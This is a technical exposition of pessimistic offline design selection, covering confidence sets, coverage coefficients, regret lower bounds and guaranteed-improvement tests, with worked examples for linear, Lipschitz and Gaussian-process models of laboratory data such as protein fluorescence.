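In the linear model, the bounds hold at every design at once whenever the noise term stays below its limit. This requires wider bounds than covering one design chosen in advance. An example is least squares with 100 features, Gaussian noise and designs that the laboratory fixed before measuring. For one design, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the prediction. To cover all designs at once, the classical method uses an ellipsoid of plausible coefficients, whose size comes from a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 11.2.

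Suppose that every coefficient is zero, so that all designs are worth zero, and that the rule may choose any feature vector of length 1. Suppose also that the measurements cover all directions equally, so that every design has the same standard error. The highest prediction is then the length of the estimated coefficient vector, typically about 10 standard errors. With the multiplier of 1.96, the pessimistic rule would give a lower bound of about 8 standard errors, and the bound would be above zero in practically every repetition, even though each design's lower bound, taken alone, is valid 97.5% of the time. With the multiplier of 11.2, the rule's lower bound is at or below zero in 95% of repetitions.

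A small average error on held-out data does not help much either. A mean squared error of 0.01 over the data distribution allows a squared error as large as 0.01/μ(x) at a design with probability μ(x), and an error of any size at a design the distribution never produces.

*Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the ellipsoid is valid only if the designs are fixed in advance and the noise is independent and identically distributed. Laboratories often choose new variants after seeing earlier results, which violates the first condition. The bound with det(Λ) allows for this, but it roughly doubles the multiplier. With 10,000 measurements and feature vectors with 100 entries and length at most 1, its β can reach 21.6σ + B. It still requires σ and B as inputs, as does the version of the ellipsoid in *Active Learning for Accurate Estimation of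 Linear Models* (2017). *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the approach to noise that is not sub-Gaussian.

Counting designs sometimes gives a tighter bound than counting features. If the laboratory fixed the measured designs in advance, a union bound over k candidates multiplies the noise part by √(2 log(2k/δ)). This multiplier is 5.9 for a million candidates and 38 for all 20²³⁷ proteins, compared with up to 110 for the ellipsoid with 4,740 features. The bound holds only if the candidate list does not depend on the measured values and the search stays within that list.

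These confidence sets come from online learning. The algorithm in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) chooses the design and the plausible coefficients that together give the highest value. The pessimistic rule uses the same kind of set but scores each design by its lowest value over that set.

### The shape of the confidence set

The set of plausible coefficients doesn't have to be an ellipsoid. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares a family of shapes. Let Σ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the records, and let θ̂ now be the ordinary least-squares estimate. Rescaling the coefficients by Σ^(1/2) makes the estimate equally precise in every direction. In these rescaled coordinates, each set contains all coefficient vectors within a certain ℓp distance of θ̂. The set is a ball for ℓ2,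 which is ordinary distance, and a cube for ℓ∞, which is the largest difference in any coordinate.

For noise of scale 1 and designs fixed in advance, the regret against a comparator x_c is at most

d^(1/p)·√(8 log(d/δ)/N)·‖v‖_q, where v = Σ^(−1/2)φ(x_c) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The vector v is long when the data say little about the comparator. For 100 features and a v of length 1, the product d^(1/p)·‖v‖_q takes these values:

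| Shape | Product | v along one axis | v spread evenly over all axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | d·max\|vⱼ\| | 100 | 10 |
| ℓ2 (ball) | √d·length of v | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ (cube) | Σ\|vⱼ\| | 1 | 10 |

The cube's bound is never worse than the others in the family, and it can be better than the ball's by a factor of √d. The ball accounts for the combined error over all directions, even if the comparator depends on only one, while the cube limits the error in each direction separately. With one indicator feature per design, the cube reproduces the count-based width, and the ball's width is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of designs.

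Li and colleagues also show that this is more than an artifact of their upper bounds. For each q, they consider all problems in which ‖v‖_q for the best choice is at most some limit, and prove that no rule can have a smaller worst-case regret than the matching ℓp rule, up to constants and a factor of log d. The ℓ∞ rule achieves this rate for every q at once. For any finite p, they construct a problem in which the ℓp rule's regret exceeds the ℓ∞ rate by about d^(1/p), with probability at least 1/4. They also ran an experiment on a pure design problem with 100 features, where the task was to choose the best vector of length 1. The ℓ2 rule did not adapt to the easier version, in which the true coefficients lay along one axis.

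The logarithmic factor can matter in practice. Every set in the family is sized by a limit on the individual coordinates, which makes the ball larger than it needs to be. For Gaussian noise, 100 features and δ = 0.05, the chi-squared ball has a radius of 11.2 in units of σ/√N, while the cube extends 4.1 in each direction. The ball therefore gives a width of 11.2 for any v of length 1. The cube gives 4.1 when v lies along one axis and 41 when v is spread evenly over all the features. The ball gives the smaller width when v has eight or more equal coordinates and the rest are zero.

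The cube also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the features leaves the linear model and the ball unchanged, but it can change ‖v‖₁ by a factor of up to √d. Indicators for amino acids have natural axes, whereas the axes of a learned embedding may be arbitrary. Li and colleagues suggest learning a good rotation first, but they leave this and the case of nonlinear objectives to future work.

### What a Bayesian bound guarantees

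The ridge formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. Jin and colleagues note that if the coefficients have a standard Gaussian prior and the noise has variance 1, then θ̂ is the posterior mean and √(φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)) is the posterior standard deviation of f(x). A Bayesian can use a far smaller β. For each design, f(x) is above f̂(x) − 1.645·s(x) with posterior probability 95%. This also holds for the selected design x̂, because x̂ is fixed once the data are known. The certified floor therefore needs no allowance for the number of designs or features.

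The 95%, however, is an average over objectives drawn from the prior, and the bound may fail almost every time for a particular objective. In the example where all 100 coefficients are zero, with a standard error of 0.1 and a standard Gaussian prior on each coefficient, the pessimistic rule typically gives a floor of about 0.8 for a design worth zero. An objective with 100 coefficients so close to zero has almost no probability under the prior, so this failure hardly affects the average, but it would matter a great deal to a laboratory with such an objective.

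Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use the Bayesian setting to avoid constructing a penalty, which they consider hard beyond linear models. Their simplest method draws one model from the posterior and chooses the best option for that model. In a design problem with scores between 0 and 1, the method draws an objective f′ and picks its best design x′. For any lower bound L that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for each objective the prior allows, with values between 0 and 1,

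E[f(x⋆) − f(x′)] ≤ E[f(x⋆) − L(x⋆)] + 2δ,

where the average is over objectives, datasets and posterior draws. Given the data, f and f′ have the same distribution, so their best designs x⋆ and x′ do too. The average of L(x⋆) therefore equals the average of L(x′), which can exceed the average of f(x′) only through the cases where L is invalid. Nobody has to compute L, so the inequality holds for the tightest valid bound.

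For step-by-step optimization, Uehara and Sun draw a new model at every step. The models agree where the data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the search cannot easily keep exploiting the same error. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best option on average over the prior, and it does not bound regret for a particular objective.

### Checking a claimed bound

A reader can first check whether the model class contains f, although data can only refute this, not confirm it. Repeated measurements of the same design give an estimate of the noise that does not depend on any model. If the errors of the best-fitting function in the class are much larger than this noise, the class does not contain f. A good fit is weaker evidence, particularly if the chosen design combines features that never occur together in the dataset.

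The value of the norm B or the Lipschitz constant K should be stated and justified by something outside the dataset, such as a physical limit on the rate of change, because the data can only give a minimum for either constant. If the data are noiseless, B must be at least the smallest norm of any function that passes through them, and K must be at least the steepest slope between any two recorded points. It also helps to double the constant and recompute L. If the chosen design changes or its lower bound drops below the best recorded value, the claim depends mainly on that constant.

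Scores between 0 and 1 automatically satisfy the sub-Gaussian part of the noise assumption with σ = 0.5, but whether their errors are independent depends on how the laboratory took its measurements. If all the measurements of a design come from one batch and share an error of 0.1, averaging 400 of them does not reduce that error, even though the count-based width falls below 0.1.

Finally, β should come from a formula with a stated δ that covers every design the search could reach. A multiplier of 2 usually gives a bound that holds for one design at a time, or on average over a prior. If the researchers picked β because it gave good results on a benchmark, the rule may work well, but the theorem does not apply to the resulting bound. The same is true if they fitted the kernel, the features or σ to the same records and then treated them as known, unless the proof allows for that fitting.

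## Checking what the data cover

The regret bound 2Γ(x_c) is useful only if the width at the comparator is small, which depends on which designs the laboratory measured. A coverage assumption expresses this requirement more generally by treating the measured designs as draws from a distribution μ and limiting a coverage coefficient C, which is large when μ gives little information about the comparator. With N measurements, regret is then at most proportional to √(C/N), so N measurements drawn from μ are about as informative as N/C measurements of the comparator itself.

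### From every design to one comparator

The greedy rule requires the strongest assumption, because its guarantee must allow for the largest width on the list. Jiang and Xie's regret bound for methods without pessimism therefore contains the largest C among all the candidates. A single design x has C = 1/μ(x). The probabilities of k designs add up to 1, so at least one is 1/k or less, and the largest C is at least k no matter how the laboratory divides its measurements. With a million candidates, the bound is uninformative until there are more than a million measurements.

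A linear model with d features weakens the requirement, because data in every direction of the feature space are enough to predict every design. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) calls a dataset equally covered if every eigenvalue of Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ is at least a constant fraction of N/d. Each eigenvalue measures the amount of data in one direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most N, so no dataset can have more than N/d in every direction. Jin and colleagues show that regret falls as 1/√N under a similar condition. A dataset of close variants of one protein fails this condition, because almost every record has the same amino acid at any given position.

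The pessimistic rule requires coverage of the comparator alone. For a comparator distribution p, Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by the largest density ratio,

C = max over x of p(x)/μ(x),

which is 1/μ(x_c) when the comparator is a single design. In the pessimistic theorem of Jiang and Xie, this number replaces the maximum over all candidates, and the rate is otherwise the same. The rule makes no use of C, so the laboratory doesn't have to know it.

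The version-space method shows where √(C/N) comes from. If the class F contains f, every function g that survives the fit to the records is close to f on average over μ: with high probability, E_μ[(f − g)²] is at most proportional to log(|F|/δ)/N. For each surviving g,

E_p[f − g] ≤ √(E_p[(f − g)²]) ≤ √(C·E_μ[(f − g)²]).

The first inequality holds because an average is at most the root mean square. The second holds because p(x) ≤ C·μ(x) at every design, so averaging a non-negative quantity over p instead of μ multiplies the average by at most C. The comparator's lower bound is the lowest value of E_p[g] among the survivors, so it lies within a multiple of √(C·log(|F|/δ)/N) of the true average.

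### Coefficients that depend on the model

The density ratio allows f − g to be any function at all, but the proof only involves differences between f and members of F. Jiang and Xie define two smaller coefficients that take this into account. With one step, the squared-error coefficient is

C_sq = max over g in F of E_p[(g − f)²] / E_μ[(g − f)²],

and the average-error coefficient is

C_avg = max over g in F of (E_p[g − f])² / E_μ[(g − f)²].

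C_avg is never larger than C_sq, and C_sq is never larger than the density ratio. For a linear model, write Σ_p and Σ_μ for the averages of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over p and μ. Then

C_sq ≤ max over u of (uᵀΣ_p u)/(uᵀΣ_μ u) and C_avg ≤ E_p[φ]ᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ E_p[φ].

C_sq is finite if the data cover every feature direction that occurs under p, even if they include none of the designs themselves. C_avg is finite if the data cover just the direction of the average feature vector. When the comparator is a single design, both equal φ(x_c)ᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ(x_c). Jin and colleagues state the corresponding condition as Λ ⪰ I + cN·φ(x_c)φ(x_c)ᵀ, which means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. The constant c plays the role of 1/C, and the regret against x_c is at most 2β/√(cN).

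The two coefficients can differ greatly when the comparator is a mixture. Suppose a laboratory's records are split equally between an original protein and a double mutant, and brightness is a baseline plus a separate effect for each of the two substitutions. Let the comparator be an equal mixture of the two single mutants. Neither is in the dataset, so the density ratio is infinite. C_sq is also infinite, because the data determine only the sum of the two effects, and one could be large and positive while the other is large and negative. But the single mutants' scores have the same total as those of the original and the double mutant, so the data determine their average, and C_avg is 1. A laboratory that makes both single mutants knows that at least one will reach this average, but not which one. Jiang and Xie note that C_avg supports only an estimate of the comparator's average, and that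 accurate values across the comparator distribution require C_sq.

Feature coverage also includes the case where f is a sum of functions of small groups of variables and the data cover the settings of each group separately.

### When a single design has zero probability

In a continuous space, such as coating thickness, any exact value has probability zero under a smooth μ. The density ratio is then infinite for any single design, even one in the dataset. For proteins, the ratio is finite but can be far too large to use. One solution is to use features, since φ(x_c)ᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ(x_c) can be small even for a design with probability zero. The other is to smooth the comparator by replacing x_c with a distribution over nearby designs.

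Suppose the records are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the comparator is uniform over a smaller cube inside it, centered at x_c with sides of length 2r. The density ratio is then (2r)⁻ᵈ. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the smoothed comparator is worse than x_c by at most Kr. Regret against x_c is therefore at most Kr plus a multiple of √((2r)⁻ᵈ/N). With r = 0.1, the density ratio is 25 in two dimensions and about 9.8 million in ten. A larger r lowers the ratio but increases Kr. With the best choice of r for a fixed class F, the regret bound shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)), so halving the bound in ten dimensions takes 4,096 times as much data.

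This guarantee applies to a rule that ranks small cubes instead of single designs. For each cube, the rule finds the lowest average that any surviving function has over the cube. It then picks the cube where this lowest average is highest, and the laboratory draws a design from that cube. Ranking single designs can give a much worse result, because L is low at every unmeasured design if F contains functions with narrow downward spikes. A well-covered cube can still have a high lower bound, because no surviving function is low throughout it.

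Another smoothed comparator gives more weight to better designs:

p(x) ∝ μ(x)·exp(ηf(x)).

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) study this distribution in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. The distribution maximizes the average of f minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ, which measures how far p departs from the data. A larger η favors high scores more strongly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the density ratio is at most e^η, even in a continuous space. For a finite list of A designs, the shortfall in this penalized objective is of order ηAC/N for small η and √(AC/N) for large η, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both rates. Because the rates depend on A rather than its logarithm, they are of no use for a list of all possible proteins.

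If F may contain any function, C_avg equals E_μ[(p/μ)²]. If scores under μ are also normally distributed, a comparator of this form whose average score is t standard deviations above the data's average has C_avg = exp(t²), which is 55 for t = 2, about 8,100 for t = 3 and 8.9 million for t = 4. A dataset the size of the fluorescence one, with 56,086 records, is then equivalent to about 1,000 direct measurements of the comparator at t = 2 but only about seven at t = 3. The highest of 56,086 normal draws is typically more than four standard deviations above the average. Smoothing alone therefore doesn't give a useful guarantee against a comparator as good as the best record, and any such guarantee has to use a model that connects different designs.

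### Lower bounds on regret

The dependence on the comparator's uncertainty applies to other rules as well as the pessimistic one. Suppose a laboratory has run 100 pass-or-fail tests on each of two designs. One design succeeds with probability 0.525 and the other with probability 0.475, but the laboratory doesn't know which is which. The worse design has the higher sample mean about 24% of the time, and no rule can have a lower chance of error under both assignments. Every rule therefore has an expected regret of 0.012 or more under at least one assignment. With four times as many tests and half the difference between the designs, the chance of error stays about the same and the regret halves, so the unavoidable regret shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of tests.

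Jin and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. For any rule, there is a problem and a way of collecting data such that the rule's choice x′ satisfies

E[(f(x⋆) − f(x′)) / √(φ(x⋆)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x⋆))] ≥ c,

where c is an absolute constant. The pessimistic bound is 2β times the same square root, so the two agree except for β and constants. This leaves a sizable gap when there are many features, since β can grow as √d.

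Rashidinejad and colleagues give a lower bound in terms of the density ratio, for the class of problems in which 1/μ(x⋆) is at most C. If C ≥ 2, every rule has an expected regret of at least a constant times min(1, √(C/N)) on some problem in this class. The pessimistic rule achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing C. Both lower bounds describe the worst problem in a class, and they don't settle whether rules should be chosen by their worst-case performance.

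The limit is much lower when C is below 2, which means that the best design makes up more than half of the data. This can happen when the data come from an expert who usually makes the best choice. For C = 1.5, a rule that ignores the scores and picks the most frequently measured design has a regret of at most e^(−0.059N), or about 0.003 after 100 measurements, compared with 0.12 for √(C/N). The rule has no guarantee once C exceeds 2, and C is far above 2 for a laboratory that measures most of its variants once.

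### Functions we can learn but not optimize from samples

Qian and colleagues review impossibility results for three problems. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer studied maximum coverage, which means choosing a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Balkanski and Singer studied submodular minimization and convex minimization. A submodular function of a set has diminishing returns, meaning that an element adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In the table, n is the number of items or variables, and the functions in the last two rows take values between 0 and 1.

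| Problem | With free choice of evaluations | Learning from samples | Best possible guarantee from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | At least 1 − 1/e of the maximum | Nearly correct on most designs | A share of the maximum no better than 2^(−c√n), for some c > 0 |
| Submodular minimization | Exact minimum | Small average error | Within about 1/2 of the minimum |
| Convex minimization | Any desired precision | Small average error | Within about 1/2 of the minimum |

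The results in the last column hold for samples from any distribution, as long as the number of samples is polynomial in n. For convex functions, the impossibility remains even if they are strongly convex and Lipschitz.

Qian and colleagues give a similar reason for all three cases. Each function depends on a hidden partition of the variables, and the best design depends on parts of that partition that polynomially many samples almost never reveal.

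A simplified example shows how this works. A design has 1,000 switches, and a hidden partition divides them at random into groups A and B of 500 each. If a switches are on in group A and b in group B, the score is

f(x) = max(0, (a − b − 150)/350).

The best design has every switch in A on and every switch in B off, and its score is 1. If the laboratory chooses a design without knowing the partition, a and b are usually close. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they differ by enough to give a positive score is less than one in five billion. A dataset of a million records therefore has more than a 99.98% chance of containing only zero scores. These scores give the rule practically no information about the partition, so the design it returns almost certainly scores 0 as well, giving a regret of 1. Yet a surrogate that predicts 0 everywhere is correct for practically every design drawn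 from the data distribution.

The difficulty here is coverage, not the size of the model class. F contains one function for each partition, so it has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members and log|F| is below 693. A few thousand records are enough to make log|F|/N small. But nearly all the other functions in F agree with f on almost every recorded design and give 0 at the best design, so C_sq is typically in the billions, whatever distribution the records come from. The pessimistic theorem still holds, but every comparator that the data cover well scores 0.

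The published constructions are more elaborate because their functions must also be coverage, submodular or convex functions. These properties let an algorithm that can evaluate any design find a good one efficiently. Such an algorithm would also fail on the simplified example because of its flat region.

Stronger assumptions or a weaker goal can avoid the impossibility. Qian and colleagues describe a condition called recoverability, under which the surrogate is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of f at every design. This restores the usual guarantee of nearly 1 − 1/e for maximum coverage, but the condition is too strong for most practical problems. Chen and coauthors assume that each sample shows which elements the chosen sets contain, as well as the score. Rosenfeld and coauthors compare the choice only with designs in a sampled subset. This weaker goal is achievable exactly when the functions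 are learnable in the approximate sense used for maximum coverage.

### Checking a proposed design

Although the laboratory can't calculate C for the best possible design, it can check whether a proposed design has as much support in the data as its best recorded designs do:

1. Choose the features or the kernel, and compute Λ or the kernel matrix from all the records.
2. Compute s(x)² = φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x), or the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, at several of the designs with the highest recorded values, since noise may hide which is best.
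3. Compute the same quantity at the proposal.
4. Compare the proposal's width, β·s(x), with its predicted advantage over the recorded designs. If the width is larger, the advantage could be due entirely to error in the surrogate.

Converting s² into an equivalent number of direct measurements makes it easier to interpret. For ridge regression with λ = 1 and a feature vector of length 1, this number is 1/s² − 1. For a Gaussian process with noise variance σ², it is σ²(1/s² − 1/c(x, x)), where c(x, x) is the prior variance. The table applies this to the earlier linear-model example, in which the laboratory measured features (1, 0, 0) 399 times and (0, 1, 0) 24 times. The last column is φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x), with Σ averaged over the records.

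| Features | s² | Equivalent measurements | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.0025 | 399 | 1.06 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.04 | 24 | 17.6 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.021 | 46 | 9.3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The unmeasured design in the third row has better support than the one the laboratory measured 24 times. But s² alone can mislead. In the last row, it is finite only because of the penalty λ, which acts like a prior belief that the coefficients are small, and the data contribute nothing. Jin and colleagues also interpret ½·log(1 + s²), for noise of variance 1, as the amount of information that one more measurement of the design would provide about the coefficients. This is 0.35 for the last row and about 0.001 for the first.

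Recorded designs have an advantage in this comparison because their own measurements contribute to Λ. If the laboratory measured a design once, removing that record raises its s² to s²/(1 − s²). Comparing the proposal's s² with these adjusted values shows whether the proposal is further from the data than the best recorded designs are from the other records.

If the proposal has poor support, the eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues νⱼ of Λ show which features are responsible, since

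s(x)² = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀφ(x))²/νⱼ.

The largest terms in the sum come from the combinations of features with too little data. Chandak and colleagues study datasets in which only a few directions are weak in this way, and show that the usual bounds are too wide for them. Suppose there are 100 features, 4 eigenvalues equal 1 and the other 96 equal 10,000. With designs fixed in advance and Gaussian noise of scale σ, the 95% ellipsoid allows an error of 11.2σ for a unit-length design in one of the four weak directions. But with the same probability, the error of an ordinary least-squares fit is below about 3.1σ for all unit-length designs at once, because the other 96 directions contribute almost nothing. In their setting the laboratory can measure the weak directions later, whereas an offline laboratory can only avoid them or accept the wider margin.

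These calculations assume that the model is correct. Jin and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free" because it makes no assumption about coverage, but it still requires f to be linear in the features. Since s² doesn't depend on the recorded scores, it can't reveal a poor fit. The design (0.71, 0.71, 0) appears well covered only because the model assumes that two effects the laboratory measured separately can be added together.

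Adding features that the first model left out tests how much a result depends on this assumption. For example, the product of the first two features is zero in every record and 0.5 at the proposal. Including it raises s at the proposal from 0.15 to 0.52 and makes the proposal's coverage coefficient infinite. More measurements of the same two designs can't bring s below 0.5. If the dataset contains other designs that combine the two features, the laboratory can leave them out, refit the original model and check whether its errors on them stay within the stated widths. Otherwise, the data can't test the assumption, and support for the proposal has to come from outside knowledge that the two effects are additive.

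## Working out how much improvement is guaranteed

The theorem guarantees that the chosen design is not much worse than a well-covered design the laboratory already has, but it does not guarantee any improvement. If the comparator is the best recorded design, x_b, the theorem gives f(x̂) ≥ f(x_b) − 2Γ(x_b). Even if the width at x_b is zero, this implies only that the chosen design is at least as good as x_b.

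The certified floor gives a test for improvement. The bound guarantees a gain only if some design x has

L(x) > f(x_b).

The guaranteed improvement is L(x̂) − f(x_b). Without noise, f(x_b) is the highest recorded value. If L is also the highest lower bound that the assumptions allow, then L(x̂) ≤ f(x_b) means that no rule can guarantee a gain, because for every design, some function that fits the records and the assumptions gives a score no higher than the best recorded value.

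With noisy data the laboratory doesn't know f(x_b), so it has to use an upper bound instead. The surrogate's error is at most Γ, so f(x_b) is at most the largest value of f̂(x) + Γ(x) among the recorded designs, and L(x̂) must exceed that value to guarantee an improvement. No recorded design can pass this test, because its lower bound is never above its own upper bound. The highest recorded value can't serve as the upper bound because, although it tends to be too high, it may fall below f(x_b) by chance in a given dataset.

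One poorly measured design can make the noisy test impossible to pass. In the earlier example with three designs, C had two measurements and a width of 1.094, so its true value could be anything up to the maximum score of 1. The laboratory can make a narrower claim by naming the design it wants to beat. To show an improvement over A, a new design's lower bound must exceed A's upper bound of 0.687.

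### No structure

If the laboratory assumes nothing about how the scores of different designs are related, Kuba and colleagues represent pessimism by setting the prediction for every unseen design to minus infinity. The rule then returns a recorded design, and without noise it returns the best one. If scores can't fall below zero, a lower bound of zero for unseen designs has much the same effect.

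No better bound is available, because f could take its lowest possible value at every unmeasured design and still match all the records. The guaranteed improvement is therefore zero, and the result depends entirely on which designs the laboratory measured. Ten variable positions and 20 amino acids give about 10¹³ sequences. If the laboratory chose 56,086 of them uniformly at random, the chance of including the best one would be about one in 180 million.

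### Lipschitz functions without noise

A Lipschitz condition gives useful lower bounds for unseen designs, but it still can't guarantee any improvement. With exact records and a limit K on the rate of change, the bound was

L(x) = maxᵢ [yᵢ − K‖x − xᵢ‖].

Let y_b be the highest recorded value and x_b the design that achieved it. Each term in the maximum that defines L(x) is at most yᵢ, which is at most y_b, so L(x) ≤ y_b everywhere. The term for x_b equals y_b at x_b itself, so the maximum of L is y_b. At an unrecorded design every distance is positive, so L is strictly below y_b. The rule therefore always returns a recorded design.

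For example, suppose designs are numbers from 0 to 2, K is 1, and the records at 0, 1 and 2 have values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The upper bound in the table at a design x is the lowest of the limits yᵢ + K|x − xᵢ|.

| x | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.45 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The highest guaranteed value is 0.6, at x = 1. The design at x = 1.45 could be worth as much as 1.05, a gain of 0.45, but it could also be worth only 0.15, so the pessimistic rule stays at x = 1. Since no design can be worth more than 1.05, the rule's regret is at most 0.45.

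A better estimate of K doesn't raise the floor. The smallest K the records allow is 0.4, the slope between the first two. With K = 0.4, the highest possible score falls to 0.75, but the floor stays at 0.6. More records can raise the floor only if one of them has a higher score. The Lipschitz condition limits only how fast f changes, so f may fall in every direction from the best record.

### Smooth Gaussian processes without noise

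Smoothness can provide the missing information about direction. If f is rising at x_b and can't change direction too abruptly, f must exceed y_b nearby. The calculation uses the Gaussian-process bound L(x) = f̂(x) − β·s(x). As *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) notes, the posterior mean f̂ passes through every exact record and the variance is zero there, so L(x_b) = y_b.

Now move a small distance t from x_b in a direction v, where v has length 1. The change in f is approximately t times its slope in that direction. Since f(x_b) is known exactly, all the uncertainty about f at the new design comes from uncertainty about the slope. Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Local Bayesian optimization via maximizing probability of descent*, give the posterior distribution of the slope, which is Gaussian with mean vᵀm and variance vᵀVv. Here m and V are the posterior mean and covariance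 of the gradient at x_b, and both come from derivatives of the kernel. For small t,

f̂(x) ≈ y_b + t·vᵀm and s(x) ≈ t·√(vᵀVv), so L(x) ≈ y_b + t·(vᵀm − β√(vᵀVv)).

The mean and the deviation both change linearly with distance, so moving a shorter distance doesn't make the comparison more favorable. L rises away from x_b only if the slope of the mean exceeds β times the slope of the deviation. Nguyen and colleagues look for the direction in which a function is most likely to fall. With the sign reversed, their Theorem 3.1 shows that the ratio of the two slopes is largest in the direction V⁻¹m, where it equals √(mᵀV⁻¹m). The test near x_b is therefore

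β < √(mᵀV⁻¹m).

This is a local test, and L may also exceed y_b further away or near another record.

The direction V⁻¹m can differ greatly from the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Suppose the expected slopes along two coordinates are 1 and 0.5, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, and let β = 2. In the direction of the expected gradient, the prediction rises by 1.12 per unit of distance but L falls by 0.67. Along the second coordinate, the prediction rises by 0.5 and L rises by 0.3. A search that follows the gradient of f̂ would miss this guaranteed improvement.

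The ratio of the slope's mean to its standard deviation determines whether L rises, but not by how much. *GRAPE* (2026) compares two directions whose slopes, with the sign reversed here, have means of 2 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both have a ratio of 2, so the objective rises with probability 0.977 in each. If it rises, the expected slopes are about 2.05 and 0.21. With β = 1, L rises ten times as fast in the first direction as in the second.

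### What a larger β buys and costs

The choice of β can determine whether L rises or falls. For the three records from the Lipschitz example, the Gaussian kernel c(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a prior mean of zero give a posterior slope at x = 1 with a mean of 0.210 and a standard deviation of 0.386. L therefore rises there only if β is below 0.545. With the common choice β = 2, L falls by 0.56 per unit of distance.

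For exact records, a valid β follows directly from the limit B on the norm of f. The difference f − f̂ is zero at every record, and its squared norm is ‖f‖² − ‖f̂‖². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error at x by s(x) times the norm of this difference, so it is enough to set

β = √(B² − ‖f̂‖²), where ‖f̂‖² = yᵀC⁻¹y.

In the example ‖f̂‖ is 0.64. A larger β makes the bound valid for functions with larger norms, but it reduces the guaranteed improvement:

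| β | Largest norm covered | Chosen x | Certified floor | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.609 | 0.009 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 |

With β = 0 the rule is greedy, and its floor is valid only if f is exactly f̂. The bound guarantees some improvement as long as B is below 0.84, the smallest norm of any function that passes through the three records and is flat at x = 1. At or above that value, the assumptions allow such a function, so we can't conclude that f rises there. A laboratory that assumed B = 0.7 and then doubled it to 1.4 as a check would lose the guarantee.

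The choice of kernel matters as much as β. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* argues that this kernel makes the posterior variance far too small. If so, the test is too easy to pass and the floor may be invalid. A Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, a common choice for rougher functions, gives almost the same expected slope in the example, 0.201. But the standard deviation of the slope increases to 0.946, so L rises only if β is below 0.21. With the still rougher exponential kernel, s(x) grows as the square root of the distance from a record. Close to the record, that growth is much larger than any linear change in the mean, so L falls in every direction for any positive β.

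When the records are exact, the only harm from an excessively large β is missed improvement, because L(x_b) remains y_b and the rule can always return x_b. Noise removes this protection, because a very large β makes the rule rank the most precisely measured designs highest, almost regardless of their scores. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier three-design example had also measured a fourth design 10,000 times and found a mean of 0.3. If it multiplied all its widths by five, the rule would rank this design above A, whose sample mean is 0.61.

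One remedy is to apply pessimism to the improvement over a reference design x_r instead of to the score itself. The rule then maximizes a lower bound on f(x) − f(x_r). This bound is zero at x = x_r, so the rule can fall back on the reference however large the confidence widths are. Jiang and Xie note that the choice is never worse than the reference if the method's set of candidate models contains the true one. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the policy that collected the data as its reference. Under its assumptions, the learned policy is no worse than the reference for any β ≥ 0, whereas ordinary pessimism gives an improvement only for some settings. But β is a penalty weight in the training objective, so this result does not extend to confidence widths, which still have to be large enough to be valid.

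### Guaranteed and realized improvement

The chosen design may be better than every recorded one even when the bound can't guarantee it. If the records are exact and the bound equals y_b at x_b, this can happen only if there is a tie, because otherwise the rule chooses an unrecorded design only when its L is higher than y_b. With noise, the recorded designs have positive widths too, so an unrecorded design can have the highest lower bound and still fail the test.

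For example, suppose that in the earlier linear model, with β = 2.95, the true coefficients of the first two features are 0.6 and 0.7, and the noise averages out exactly.

| Features | Measurements | True value | Prediction | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 399 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 24 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

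The rule chooses the unmeasured design, which is 0.22 better than the best recorded one. But the chosen design's lower bound is 0.47, and the laboratory can't rule out that the second design is worth more than that.

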